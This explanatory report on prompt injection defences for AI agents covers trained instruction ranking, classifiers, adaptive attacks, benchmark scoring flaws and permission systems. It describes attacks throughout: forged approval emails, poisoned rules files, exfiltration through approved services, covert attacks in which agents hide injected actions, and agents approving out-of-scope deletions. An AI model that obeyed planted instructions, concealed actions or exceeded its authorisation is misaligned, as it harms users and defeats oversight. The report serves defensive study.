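Injected text can do only what the assistant's permissions allow, and only if the model follows it. To prevent the model from following it, developers train the model to give outsiders' instructions less weight, and they screen what it reads with a second, usually smaller, model. Both methods have produced failure rates close to zero in published tests, but most of those rates rose sharply when researchers designed attacks for the particular defence.

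### Training a model to rank its sources

A role label on a message has no effect unless the model has learned to act on it. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, summarise a proposal by Wallace and colleagues to teach models a fixed order of authority, with the developer's system message first, then the user, then tool results and other outside content. A web page can still supply facts, but if its instructions conflict with the user's request, the model should follow the user.

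Meta SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 model, was similarly trained to ignore planted instructions. Its developers gave it tasks containing such instructions, each with one answer that kept to the task and one that obeyed the planted text. Training made the first answer more likely and the second less likely. The developers reported that attacks then succeeded only 2% of the time on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks.

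This training can also have unwanted effects. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) compared SecAlign with the ordinary Llama model as an email assistant. In half of the tests, the user asked only for a summary, so the assistant should not have sent anything. Some of the emails said an automated reply would be fine, and others falsely claimed that the assistant already had approval to send one.

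| User asked only for a summary | Llama 3.3 sent a reply | SecAlign sent a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Email invited an automated reply | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| Email claimed prior approval | 54.0% | 88.2% |

When the user did want replies, both models sent them in more than 97% of cases. SecAlign had therefore become more likely to act on a polite business email, although its training was meant to make it less likely to follow outsiders' instructions. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training may have covered only text that looks like an attack. They tested one trained model in one setting, so the result doesn't show that training models to rank instructions usually backfires.

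They also gave both models 4,300 emails containing injections written for a public contest, and asked them to summarize the emails and warn about anything suspicious. Neither model sent an email, but Llama reported 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign only 54.6%. Ignoring an attack protects the user at that moment, but a company that isn't told about it can't look for the attacker's other attempts.

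### Classifiers that screen what the model reads

An injection classifier scores each piece of text for how much it resembles an attack. If the score passes a threshold, the harness withholds the text or stops the response. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes most of these classifiers as small language models trained on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks. A company can add one to any assistant without retraining the main model. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text, which was the problem with Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner for tool descriptions.

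A classifier that reads only the incoming text also lacks information it may need. An email saying "your assistant may confirm this" is an attack only if the user hasn't agreed to it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two of Meta's classifiers on 4,200 pairs of almost identical emails, where only one email in each pair falsely claimed that the user had approved something. They measured how often each classifier scored a randomly chosen email with a false claim above a randomly chosen harmless one. The results were 43% and 59%, compared with 50% for guessing.

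This test was hard because the researchers deliberately kept the usual attack vocabulary out of the emails. It shows that a classifier can't determine who has authority from the wording alone. It provides little evidence about cruder attacks, which classifiers catch more easily.

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested defences for agents that work through a computer's command line, using a subset of cases in which attacks were especially successful. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 58.2% of the time. Classifiers built to screen chat messages reduced this to about 44%, and adding security instructions to the agent's prompt reduced it to 14.3%. The added instructions may be less effective against attackers who change their approach. Other prompt-based defences had even lower attack success rates in tests with a fixed set of attacks, but failed when attackers adapted.

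### What happens when the attacker adapts

Most published tests of defences use a collection of known attacks, but a real attacker can change the text and try again when an attack fails. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences against such adaptive attacks. They used software that repeatedly revised its attacks based on the results, and ran a competition with more than 500 people. Ten of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection and two were for jailbreaks.

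| Defence | Method | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by its source | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to separate instructions from data | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore planted instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Classifiers | Above 90% for each |
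| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret test task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls | 95%, or 76% if the attacker did not know the defence |

Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. On the same benchmark, the attack success rate against SecAlign rose from 2% to 96%. In a subset of the tests, attack software succeeded in 69% of the scenarios, while human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

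These results show that the defences can be broken, but not how much effort it takes. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power. When they attacked a classifier, they also let the attacking software see the classifier's score after each attempt. A stranger filing a bug report would normally get no such feedback from the victim's system, though they could practise on their own copy if the model and the classifier were publicly available. The tests also differed between defences, so PIGuard's 71% is not good evidence that it is the best of the ten.

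Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, but they object to treating a low success rate for old attacks as proof of security. A defence that has stopped every attack in a public collection may have learned to recognise only those attacks.

### Where the figure of 85% comes from

Maloyan and Namiot's January 2026 review is the source of the 85% figure that people often misquote as the success rate of prompt injection against coding assistants. The review covers 78 earlier studies, contains no new experiments, and uses the number for two other claims.

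In *MCPSecBench*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tried 17 types of attack on Claude Desktop, Cursor and an assistant using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They report that more than 85% of these types compromised at least one of the three platforms. The figure includes attacks that the other two platforms blocked every time, so testing more platforms could raise it but never lower it.

Counting the types of attack that worked at least once reveals little about how well models resist injected instructions. In the paper's revised version of February 2026, all 17 types did, which would give a score of 100%. But indirect prompt injection succeeded in only 33.3% of attempts on Claude Desktop, 26.7% on Cursor and none on the OpenAI assistant, with 15 attempts on each. Several of the 17 types, such as intercepting network traffic, don't involve prompt injection.

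The review's other claim is that adaptive attacks succeed more than 85% of the time against the best defences. It cites Nasr and colleagues, but its table does not match their results:

| Defence | Rate in Maloyan and Namiot's review | Rate in Nasr and colleagues' paper |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | 93% | Above 90% |
| PromptGuard | 91% | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | 89% | 71% |
| Model Armor | 78% | Above 90% |
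| TaskTracker | 85% | Not among the 12 defences |
| Instruction detection | 82% | Not among the 12 defences |

Even in the review's own column, only three of the six rates exceed 85%. The original experiments also tested particular defences, often in simulated office work, rather than coding assistants as people use them.

The AIShellJack study did test coding assistants, and its attack success rates of 41% to 84% are the nearest support for the popular claim. But the tests used poisoned rules files, automatic approval of every command, and models from 2025. The review misreports this study too, listing data exfiltration as the most successful type of attack, at 84%, when Liu and colleagues found that it had the lowest success rate, at 55.6%.

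### What developers report about newer models

AI companies publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it and what they found. The card Anthropic released on 5 February 2026 gave injection results for four kinds of agent, according to VentureBeat. In one set of results, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without added safeguards. When the attacker had 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

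Later models did much better, at least in coding. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, reports that adaptive attacks on coding tasks had a success rate of 0.41% against that model, compared with 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic also writes that Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, had the best result yet on an injection benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan.

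OpenAI's results differ greatly between direct and indirect attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports figures that OpenAI updated on 3 August. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of three versions of the model, failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-ranking instructions. OpenAI generated these attacks with GPT-Red, a model it had trained to attack other models. Indirect injections succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, and 3.32% and 2.94% against the other two versions, Terra and Luna.

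Sol's rate for indirect attacks is about 75 times its rate for direct ones. The two tests used different attacks, so the ratio isn't exact, but the indirect rate is more relevant to anyone choosing a model for an agent. If a company advertised only the 0.05% rate for direct attacks, it would be describing a threat that matters little to a developer whose assistant reads strangers' bug reports.

The OpenAI and Anthropic figures can't be used to rank the two companies' models, because each company chose its own tasks, attacks and number of attempts. The figures also cover models that are no longer the newest. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and its system card has its own section on prompt injection in agentic systems, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). A rate measured on Fable 5 in June can't be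 assumed to hold for Fable 5.2, nor can a rate measured on GPT-5.6 be assumed to hold for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Neither company's figures cover Google's Gemini 4.

None of 720 attempts succeeded in the July test of three models in Claude Code, but a true success rate as high as 0.4% could plausibly produce the same result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

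### From one attempt to many

An attacker usually needs to succeed only once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Claude Opus 4.8 complied with poisoned tool descriptions about 1.5% of the time, and at that rate 100 attempts would have about a 78% chance of at least one success. Claude Fable 5 complied about 0.4% of the time, which would give about a 33% chance. Even a very resistant model could therefore be a poor sole defence for something valuable.

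Real attempts are not independent, and assuming that they are can make the estimated risk too high or too low. Suppose 15 out of every 1,000 hostile texts always work on a certain model and the rest never do, so the measured success rate is 1.5%. An attacker who picks one text at random and sends it 100 times has a 1.5% chance of success, while one who sends 100 different texts has about a 78% chance. Isbarov and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their pipeline tests, where all five runs of an attack on a given model had the same outcome.

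Anthropic's February results show the same effect on a larger scale. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, so if attempts had been independent, the chance of at least one success in 24 attempts would have been more than 99%. The reported rate after 200 attempts was only 78.6%, probably because some scenarios were much harder to attack than others and repeated attempts on them kept failing.

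Attacks can also succeed more often as an attacker learns. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian first sent Claude Sonnet 4.6 one prepared email in each of 150 scenarios, and 0.67% of these attacks succeeded. They then had a second copy of the model write new emails, with up to 45 attempts per scenario. These succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios, whereas independent attempts at the original rate would have succeeded in about 26%.

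Learning from failures explains only part of this increase, because the attacking model's first email already worked in 61.4% of cases. The attacking model had the target's system prompt and wrote a different kind of email from the prepared ones. The original 0.67% was accurate for the prepared emails but gave almost no indication of how the assistant would handle better ones.

If an attacker targets 10,000 developers who use the same model with similar settings, a text that works on one of them may work on most of the others. The average number of victims could be the same as if each attempt succeeded or failed independently, but results would vary much more between campaigns, with many having no victims and a few having thousands.

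### Errors in the scoring

A success rate also depends on what researchers count as a success. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, examined an existing benchmark whose software counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted. It did not check the tool call's arguments, which specify what the tool should do.

The user's task often needs the same tool as the injected instruction. Suppose a user asks an agent to check a list of suppliers against a database, and a planted note tells it to copy the suppliers' bank details. An agent that ignores the note still has to query the database to check the names. The benchmark would have counted that correct behaviour as a successful attack.

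Shaw scored the same 258 recorded runs both ways. Looking only at the tool's name gave 56 successful attacks (21.7%), and checking the arguments gave three (1.2%).

The benchmark had another fault that was just as serious. Its software inserted the planted text only if a field in the test's description contained an expected phrase. As a result, 39 of the 43 attacks never reached the agent, but the benchmark still included them in its results. Shaw reports that one open model's attack success rate, published as 62.8%, fell to zero after he corrected the faults. The model read the planted text in 41 of the 43 attacks and never followed it.

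Undelivered attacks would normally make a model look safer than it is, while the scoring error makes it look more vulnerable. The errors won't necessarily cancel out, and readers can't detect either one from the final percentage alone. Shaw recommends that researchers save a full record of every run so others can rescore it. He audited only one benchmark, so his findings don't show that most published rates are wrong by a similar amount.

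Careful scoring methods can also disagree. INFUSE scored attacks on 19 models in two ways. A language model that read the record of each run classified 19.6% of attacks as successful on average, while automatic checks of the agent's actions and the machine's final state found 15.4%. The language model counted an attack as successful if the planted text had influenced the agent's actions, which can happen without leaving a trace that an automatic check would find.

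### Attacks that the user never hears about

Most studies count a successful attack the same way whether or not the user could have noticed it. In *Will the User Ever Know?*, Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) call a successful attack overt if the agent's final reply mentions the injected action, and covert if the reply gives no sign of it. For example, a user might ask what they spent in March, and an instruction hidden in a transaction record might make the agent change the user's password. If the attack is covert, the reply gives the correct total for March without mentioning the password change.

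Lee and colleagues studied 2,087 successful attacks on four models to find out why some stayed hidden. The main difference was what the agent did last. In 70.9% of the overt cases, it stopped working after the injected action, and its reply tended to describe that action. In 67.7% of the covert cases, it returned to the user's task before replying, so the reply was about the task. An agent's final reply usually summarises its most recent work, which is enough to explain this pattern without assuming an intention to deceive.

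An agent that finishes its assigned job may therefore be more dangerous, because the user has no reason to look further. Lee and colleagues also showed that an attacker can increase the share of covert successes. However, their measure covers only the final reply. A user could still discover the password change by opening the record of tool calls, if the product keeps one and displays it clearly.

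Successful covert attacks also limit what companies know about attacks on their own systems. If users report only what they notice, most reports will describe overt attacks. A company that receives few complaints might have a resistant model, or its assistants might be following injected instructions before completing their users' tasks.

### The argument that complete resistance is impossible

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that better training will not eliminate prompt injection, because some attacks are indistinguishable from legitimate requests. Their argument would apply even to a model that perfectly separated instructions from data, whereas the earlier proof concerns models that process the two in the same way.

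Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian start from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. In this theory, whether it is appropriate to share information depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and under what conditions it is shared. For example, a patient's test results may properly go to a doctor but not to an employer. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same five questions to an agent's actions. An injection succeeds by giving the agent a false answer to one of them, for instance by claiming that the user has already agreed.

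Suppose an agent that handles travel refunds receives an email saying that the head of department has approved a claim. The statement may be true, or an attacker may have made it up. If the agent has exactly the same information in both cases, it must pay with the same probability, *p*, in both. It therefore pays the attacker with probability *p* and wrongly refuses the honest employee with probability 1 − *p*. For example, an agent that pays 90% of the honest claims also pays 90% of the forged ones. The two error rates add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

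The proof is correct, but it applies only when the agent has the same information in both cases. If the agent can look up the approval in the company's records, its information differs between the two cases and the proof does not hold. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say they have not shown that pairs of cases with identical information exist in every use of an agent. They predict, but do not prove, that such pairs will become more common as agents work with less supervision.

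The experiment with the email assistant supports the argument less strongly than its attack success rate of 96.7% suggests. Many of the successful emails contained a forged message from the user, which an assistant with access to the user's sent mail might have been able to check. The researchers had also told the assistant to act without asking the user for confirmation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often believed the forgeries, but a model that checked them, or accepted approval only from the user directly, could have done better.

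The same emails, unchanged, also succeeded 89.3% of the time on GPT-5.2 and 63.3% on the newer GPT-5.4. Another of the paper's experiments had no attacker. A colleague's message combined a task the user had authorised with an unauthorised request to email someone outside the company. GPT-5.2 sent the outside email in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that outside emails needed their approval, the rates fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two. Many of these failures therefore came from unclear instructions, which a user can correct in one sentence.

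The argument is compatible with the fall from 2.09% to 0.41% between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, because the proof does not establish how often ambiguous cases occur. A request in a bug report to send a private key to an unknown server is almost never legitimate, so a model can learn to refuse it with very little inconvenience to honest users. Rates for that kind of attack could keep falling towards zero, but they would still be little evidence of how models handle requests that are legitimate most of the time.

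Coding assistants regularly receive ambiguous requests. For example, the setup instructions in Hall and Engelbrecht's hostile repository looked like those of many honest projects. Training a model to recognise attacks more accurately would help only if the files contained some sign of the attack, and an attacker can try to remove every sign. The assistant would then need information from elsewhere, such as a trusted record of who published the code, to tell hostile projects from honest ones. Without that information, it will sometimes run a hostile project's instructions, and the damage will depend on what the assistant can access.

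## Limiting what a steered assistant can do

Some injections will succeed, so designers have to decide in advance what a steered assistant can reach. Software outside the model has to enforce these limits, as with an assistant's own settings.

### Permissions, isolation and outgoing connections

Under the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975, a program should have only the access its current task needs. For example, an assistant that answers questions on a public repository needs only a credential that can read that repository and post comments there.

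Short-lived credentials limit the damage from theft because a stolen credential soon expires and becomes useless. Cline adopted them for npm publishing after a credential theft. However, a steered assistant can still misuse a credential before it expires.

A sandbox limits what a program can access on the machine. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reports that Claude Code's sandbox lets commands write only to the folder where the user started it and its subfolders. This protects the rest of the disk from deletion, but not the project's own files. A limit on writing also doesn't stop the assistant from reading a private key, so a sandbox has to restrict reading as well.

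*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that Codex's sandbox blocks network access by default and Claude Code's allows only approved domains. Either setting can stop an assistant from uploading data to an attacker's server or downloading a hostile command, but not from sending data out through a service the company has approved, as happened in the thefts through GitHub.

| Limit | Harm it prevents | Harm it leaves |
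|---|---|---|
| A credential for one repository | Reading or changing any other repository | Anything the credential permits in that one |
| A short-lived credential | Use of a stolen credential after it expires | Misuse while the task is running |
| Isolation from other files | Theft of keys and damage outside the project | Damage to the project, or harmful code left in it |
| A list of approved domains | Contact with an attacker's own server | Data posted through an approved service |
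| No network at all | Any direct transfer out during the task | Deleted files and misleading advice |

Companies also have to distinguish limits from requests. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) ranks four ways of restraining Claude Code. A line in a project's instruction file, such as "never touch production", only expresses a preference and doesn't restrict anything. A permission rule is a real control, and a sandbox is a boundary that the operating system enforces. Individual users can switch off all three, but not the fourth, a policy managed by the organisation.

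Surapani and colleagues add the principle of complete mediation, which means checking every attempted access when it happens instead of relying on a broad permission granted at the start. They regard limiting the combined effect of many permitted calls as a largely unsolved problem. For example, the furniture company's narrow service account can look up one customer per form, but an outsider can submit thousands of forms.

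### Why people approve dangerous commands

An approval prompt lets a person review the model's request before the tool runs. That person needs to see what the call will do, which was impossible in the Cursor dialogs that hid a stolen key and most of a WhatsApp message. Even a complete display may not be enough. Wu and colleagues describe a routine command that cleans and rebuilds a project. The command removes old build files in one folder but deletes the source code and the project's history in another, where the build instructions differ, even though the prompt shows the same text in both cases.

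People who see frequent prompts also get used to clicking through them. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts (*How we built Claude Code auto mode*), and by August the figure was 97% (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are safe. But 62% of users had either bypassed permissions or chosen not to be asked again about shell commands.

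Anthropic tested how much attention people pay to permission prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who believed they were in a coding study, and replaced the text of one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts, as one would expect if approving prompts had become a habit.

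The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, so developers guarding their own machines might do better. The setting is less likely to explain the decline within sessions, because it stayed the same throughout. Claude Code's users also reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. The gap suggests that people give more thought to a few large decisions than to many small ones, though they may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

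### Automated approval in coding tools

Claude Code's auto mode gives most of these decisions to a classifier, a second model that judges whether a call is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, and announced in October that it would extend the default to most Claude apps.

Auto mode checks both what the assistant reads and what it does. A probe scans tool results and adds a warning if the text looks like an injection. A classifier then checks the proposed tool calls against the user's messages, without access to the tool results or the assistant's explanations. If a hostile file leads the assistant to try to post the project's passwords to a website, the classifier can block the request without access to the file, because the request would send passwords to a site the user did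 not mention.

In the same study, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers. It blocked 800 that people had approved, while people blocked six that it had allowed. In March, Anthropic had reported a harder test, using 52 actions from real sessions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Auto mode's classifier missed about nine of them (17%), usually because it recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. It blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls.

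The July test, in which all 720 injection attempts failed, is limited evidence for auto mode because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with all permission checks off. The effect of automated approval is clearer in the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. The attack success rate was 19.03% with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automatic reviewer, a reduction of about 70%. OpenAI had released a new version of the reviewer by the time Anthropic published these figures.

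An independent test found much higher error rates for a different kind of mistake. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks with ambiguous limits. For example, a user might ask the assistant to delete old files without saying whose. Under the benchmark's answer key, the assistant could delete only the user's own.

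| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

These rates are consistent with Anthropic's 89%, because Anthropic's test commands were plainly dangerous. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions here, neither the user's request nor anything the assistant had read contained the rule that made the action wrong, so a careful person might have approved many of them too. The researchers then added one sentence to each request stating whose files, which environment and which component the assistant could touch. With that sentence, the checkers' miss rates on the same recorded actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the checkers blocked fewer legitimate actions. In 384 full reruns with the added sentence, no assistant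 proposed an out-of-scope action.

The study had no attacker planting text to cause the out-of-scope actions, and the added sentences were always complete and correct because they came from the answer key. The study still suggests an easy habit for users, which is to state the limits of a task along with its goal.

The test also showed a drawback of hiding tool results from the checker. A command to cancel a job may contain only a number, and the job's owner appears in the tool results, which Claude Code's and Qwen Code's checkers do not read. In a separate comparison with explicit limits, giving the checker those results cut its miss rate on such commands from 60% to 4%. But attackers can put text in those results, so a checker that reads them is more exposed to injection.

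Wu and colleagues propose judging a command by its effects. Their system, Caper, saves a copy of the sandbox, runs the command there without network access, and gives another model a short report of the files read, the changes made and the connections attempted. If that model rejects the command, Caper restores the saved copy. On 682 tasks, of which 275 contained injected instructions, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% under six existing systems. On 102 tasks where the harm was hidden inside a tool, the rates were 7.8% for Caper and 35.3% to 94.1% for the others. Caper blocked only 1.0% of the harmless versions of those tasks.

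Restoring a copy cannot recall a message or undo a payment, so Caper depends on the network being closed or tightly restricted. The approver also reads command output, so hostile text can reach it.

### Following a secret through a task

Approval systems check one tool call at a time, but many data thefts combine steps that look reasonable separately. Some designs instead track where data came from and who may see it throughout the task.

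Suppose a maintainer asks an assistant to summarise a new public issue and post a reply. A stranger has written the issue and planted a request in it to consult a private file of customer names. The harness keeps labels on what the model has read:

1. The maintainer's request enters the prompt. The harness labels it trusted and suitable for anyone to read.
2. The assistant fetches the issue, which the harness labels untrusted. Everything the model writes from now on gets the same label, since the issue may have influenced it.
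3. The model follows the planted request and reads the private file. The harness allows this because the maintainer has access and nothing has left the company. It labels the contents secret, for staff only.
4. The model writes a reply. The harness does not try to work out whether the reply mentions a customer. It applies the strictest labels of anything the model has read, so the reply is both untrusted and secret.
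5. The assistant asks to post the reply. A rule in the harness compares the people allowed to read it, who are staff, with the people who can read a public comment, who are everyone. The two don't match, and the harness refuses the call.

In this example, the theft fails even though the injection succeeded. Rewording, translating or encoding the names would not help the attacker, because the label depends on what the model read, not on how it phrased the reply.

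The rule would also block some harmless replies, such as one that said only "we'll fix this next week", if the model had looked at the private file first. A person could read the blocked reply and release it, which brings back an approval prompt, though a much rarer one with a clear question. Untrusted text can still shape a public comment, for example by making a summary misleading, so a company worried about false statements or bad merges needs a further rule for those actions.

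### CaMeL and its cost in completed tasks

Much of this work on assistants began with CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL builds on Willison's earlier proposal to use two models. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program for the task. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts what the program needs from the untrusted material. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its sources and permitted readers.

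In the example, the planner would write a program that fetches the issue, has it summarised and posts the summary. The planted request would reach only the quarantined model, which cannot open the private file or add a step to the program, so the request could change only the wording of the summary. CaMeL also labels individual values instead of the whole session, so one secret value does not prevent the program from publishing a different, harmless one.

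Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, reran CaMeL on the AgentDojo benchmark while testing a system of their own. No attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed far fewer tasks:

| Model | Measure | No defence | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-max | Attacks that succeeded | 21.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3-max | Tasks completed without an attack | 66.3% | 43.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Attacks that succeeded | 15.5% | 0% |
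| Llama 3.3 70B | Tasks completed without an attack | 59.8% | 37.1% |

On Qwen3-max, CaMeL lost about a third of the tasks that the unprotected assistant could do. It also took 81.7 seconds per task instead of 6.3, because the models had to write and rewrite programs. Li, Cao and Xiao were comparing CaMeL with a competitor they had built, and a model that writes better programs might lose fewer tasks. But *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), also by researchers with a rival design, likewise found that CaMeL blocked every attack when its rules were on and that the number of completed tasks collapsed.

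Some of the loss occurs because CaMeL's planner has to write code for tool output it has not seen, whereas an ordinary assistant looks at the output before deciding how to use it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that developers had to add a full description of each tool's output format before CaMeL was reasonably useful. This is a modest job, but it has to be done for each new set of tools.

Using two models is not enough without the label rules. In the LLMbda tests, with the rules off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. Two attacks also succeeded on a task that told the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner had written a program that would carry out any instructions in the file, so the stranger's text controlled the tools. When the user delegates decisions to a document, no plan written in advance can separate the document's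 legitimate instructions from an attacker's.

### Checking a call's arguments

Labels are less of a burden if the check focuses on the part of a call that an attacker wants to change. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses an AgentDojo task in which a landlord sends notice of a rent increase and the user asks the assistant to adjust the payment. An injection in the notice is meant to redirect another standing payment to the attacker. The legitimate and hostile calls use the same tool, so a permission for "update a scheduled payment" covers both.

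Sharma and colleagues developed a test for permissions that are wider than a task needs. They present a defence with calls that the assistant never made, such as the rent update with a wrong amount, and record which ones it would have allowed. An ordinary attack test misses this weakness when the model ignores the injection, because the hostile call never reaches the defence. For the rent task, Progent allowed the correct amount and all three wrong ones. CaMeL refused all four, probably because the amount came from an outside document. A defence that completes fewer tasks doesn't always set tighter limits. Across 97 tasks, two defences left almost the same amount of unnecessary access open but differed by 37 percentage points in the share of tasks they completed.

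ToolFence turns the user's request into permissions that specify the arguments a tool call may use. One model writes these permissions from the request and a reviewed list of tools, without seeing any outside text. If the user asks to pay $100 to a company called BillPay, the model permits a single payment of that amount to that recipient. Ordinary code then checks each proposed call against the permissions and rejects a payment of $100 to someone else or a second payment to BillPay. Some arguments can come from a source the user has named, such as the account number in a particular bill. If the assistant needs to take a step that the permissions do not cover, a separate model reviews the step and may allow it.

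| Qwen3-max | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, ToolFence | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, injected text | 21.2% | 0% | 66.3% | 64.3% |
| MCPTox, poisoned tool descriptions | 38.1% | 6.1% | 67.2% | 65.4% |
| AgentLAB, attacks spread over many steps | 76.3% | 29.4% | 62.4% | 61.1% |

The completion figures are for tasks without an attack. ToolFence took 1.63 times as long as the unprotected assistant, compared with nearly 13 times for CaMeL. Li, Cao and Xiao also tested ToolFence on another benchmark, using Llama and removing one part at a time. Removing the argument checks raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 24.0%. Removing the reviewer that grants extra steps hardly changed security, but the assistant then completed fewer tasks under attack than it did with no defence.

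This approach sometimes failed in the AgentLAB tests, where attackers spread false information over several records until the harmful action looked like a necessary part of the job and the reviewer allowed it. ToolFence also let an attack through when the user's own request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's. Checking an argument's origin cannot protect a user who already believes the false information. These tests used attacks prepared in advance, and Nasr and colleagues' experience with other defences suggests that attackers who studied ToolFence would do better.

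*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) applies a similar check without a plan for each task. It relies on the fact that email and payment tools return a sender or an account in a dedicated field, while most injected text arrives in free text such as the body of a message. Fixed rules allow a destination that the user named or that a tool returned in such a field. They reject an address that appears only in the body, unless a narrow exception applies. Under AgentDojo's standard attack, no action went to an attacker's target with any of the three models tested, and the check added less than half a second per task.

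SPILLWAY's guarantee covers where something goes but not what it contains. In GitLost, the assistant posted private text on the issue it was supposed to answer, so a check on the destination alone would have found nothing wrong. Preventing that leak would have required a rule about who may read the data.

### Testing whether a rules file needs its permissions

Developers can also check for excess permissions before an assistant starts work. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for rules files. A language model first lists the permissions that a rules file's instructions would require. The software then has an assistant do an ordinary task with all of those permissions, and repeats the task, removing a different one each time. If the finished code passes the same tests without a permission, the task did not need it, and the software flags the file.

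In one example, the task is to rename a function, but the rules file also tells the assistant to upload an archive to another machine. The upload needs three permissions: reading the archive, running the transfer program and connecting to the machine. If the connection is blocked, the assistant still reads the instruction and may try to obey it, but it can finish the renaming. An attempt to connect gives the developer a specific reason to distrust the file, because the renaming didn't need the connection.

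Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious rules from the AIShellJack study and three of 85 harmless ones. Checking a harmless file took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average. Aletheia did not need a model to recognise attacks by their wording, so the neutral language that made those rules effective did not prevent their detection.

The perfect score is less surprising given that the researchers used the same small renaming task throughout, and hardly any of the actions in AIShellJack, such as searching for passwords, could help with renaming a function. A harmless instruction to publish a package after each change would be equally unnecessary for that task, so developers would have to test a file against several tasks that reflect its real purpose. Removing permissions one at a time cannot expose an attack that uses only permissions the work requires, such as an instruction to introduce a subtle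 flaw into code the assistant is supposed to edit.

### Guards that block the wrong calls

Some guards reduce attacks mainly by stopping the assistant from working. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) examined guards that check which text influenced a proposed tool call. If a user asks to send money to Alice, the assistant may have to look up her account number, and the result will strongly influence the payment. An injection that changes the recipient also influences it. Outside text can therefore heavily influence an action that the user chose.

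The researchers wrote 24 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair involved the same action, such as a payment, but one needed value came from the user in the first case and from a legitimate tool in the second. A score of the kind these guards use indicated greater suspicion for the second case in all 24 pairs. On average, this harmless change moved the score further than replacing the authorised action with an unauthorised one.

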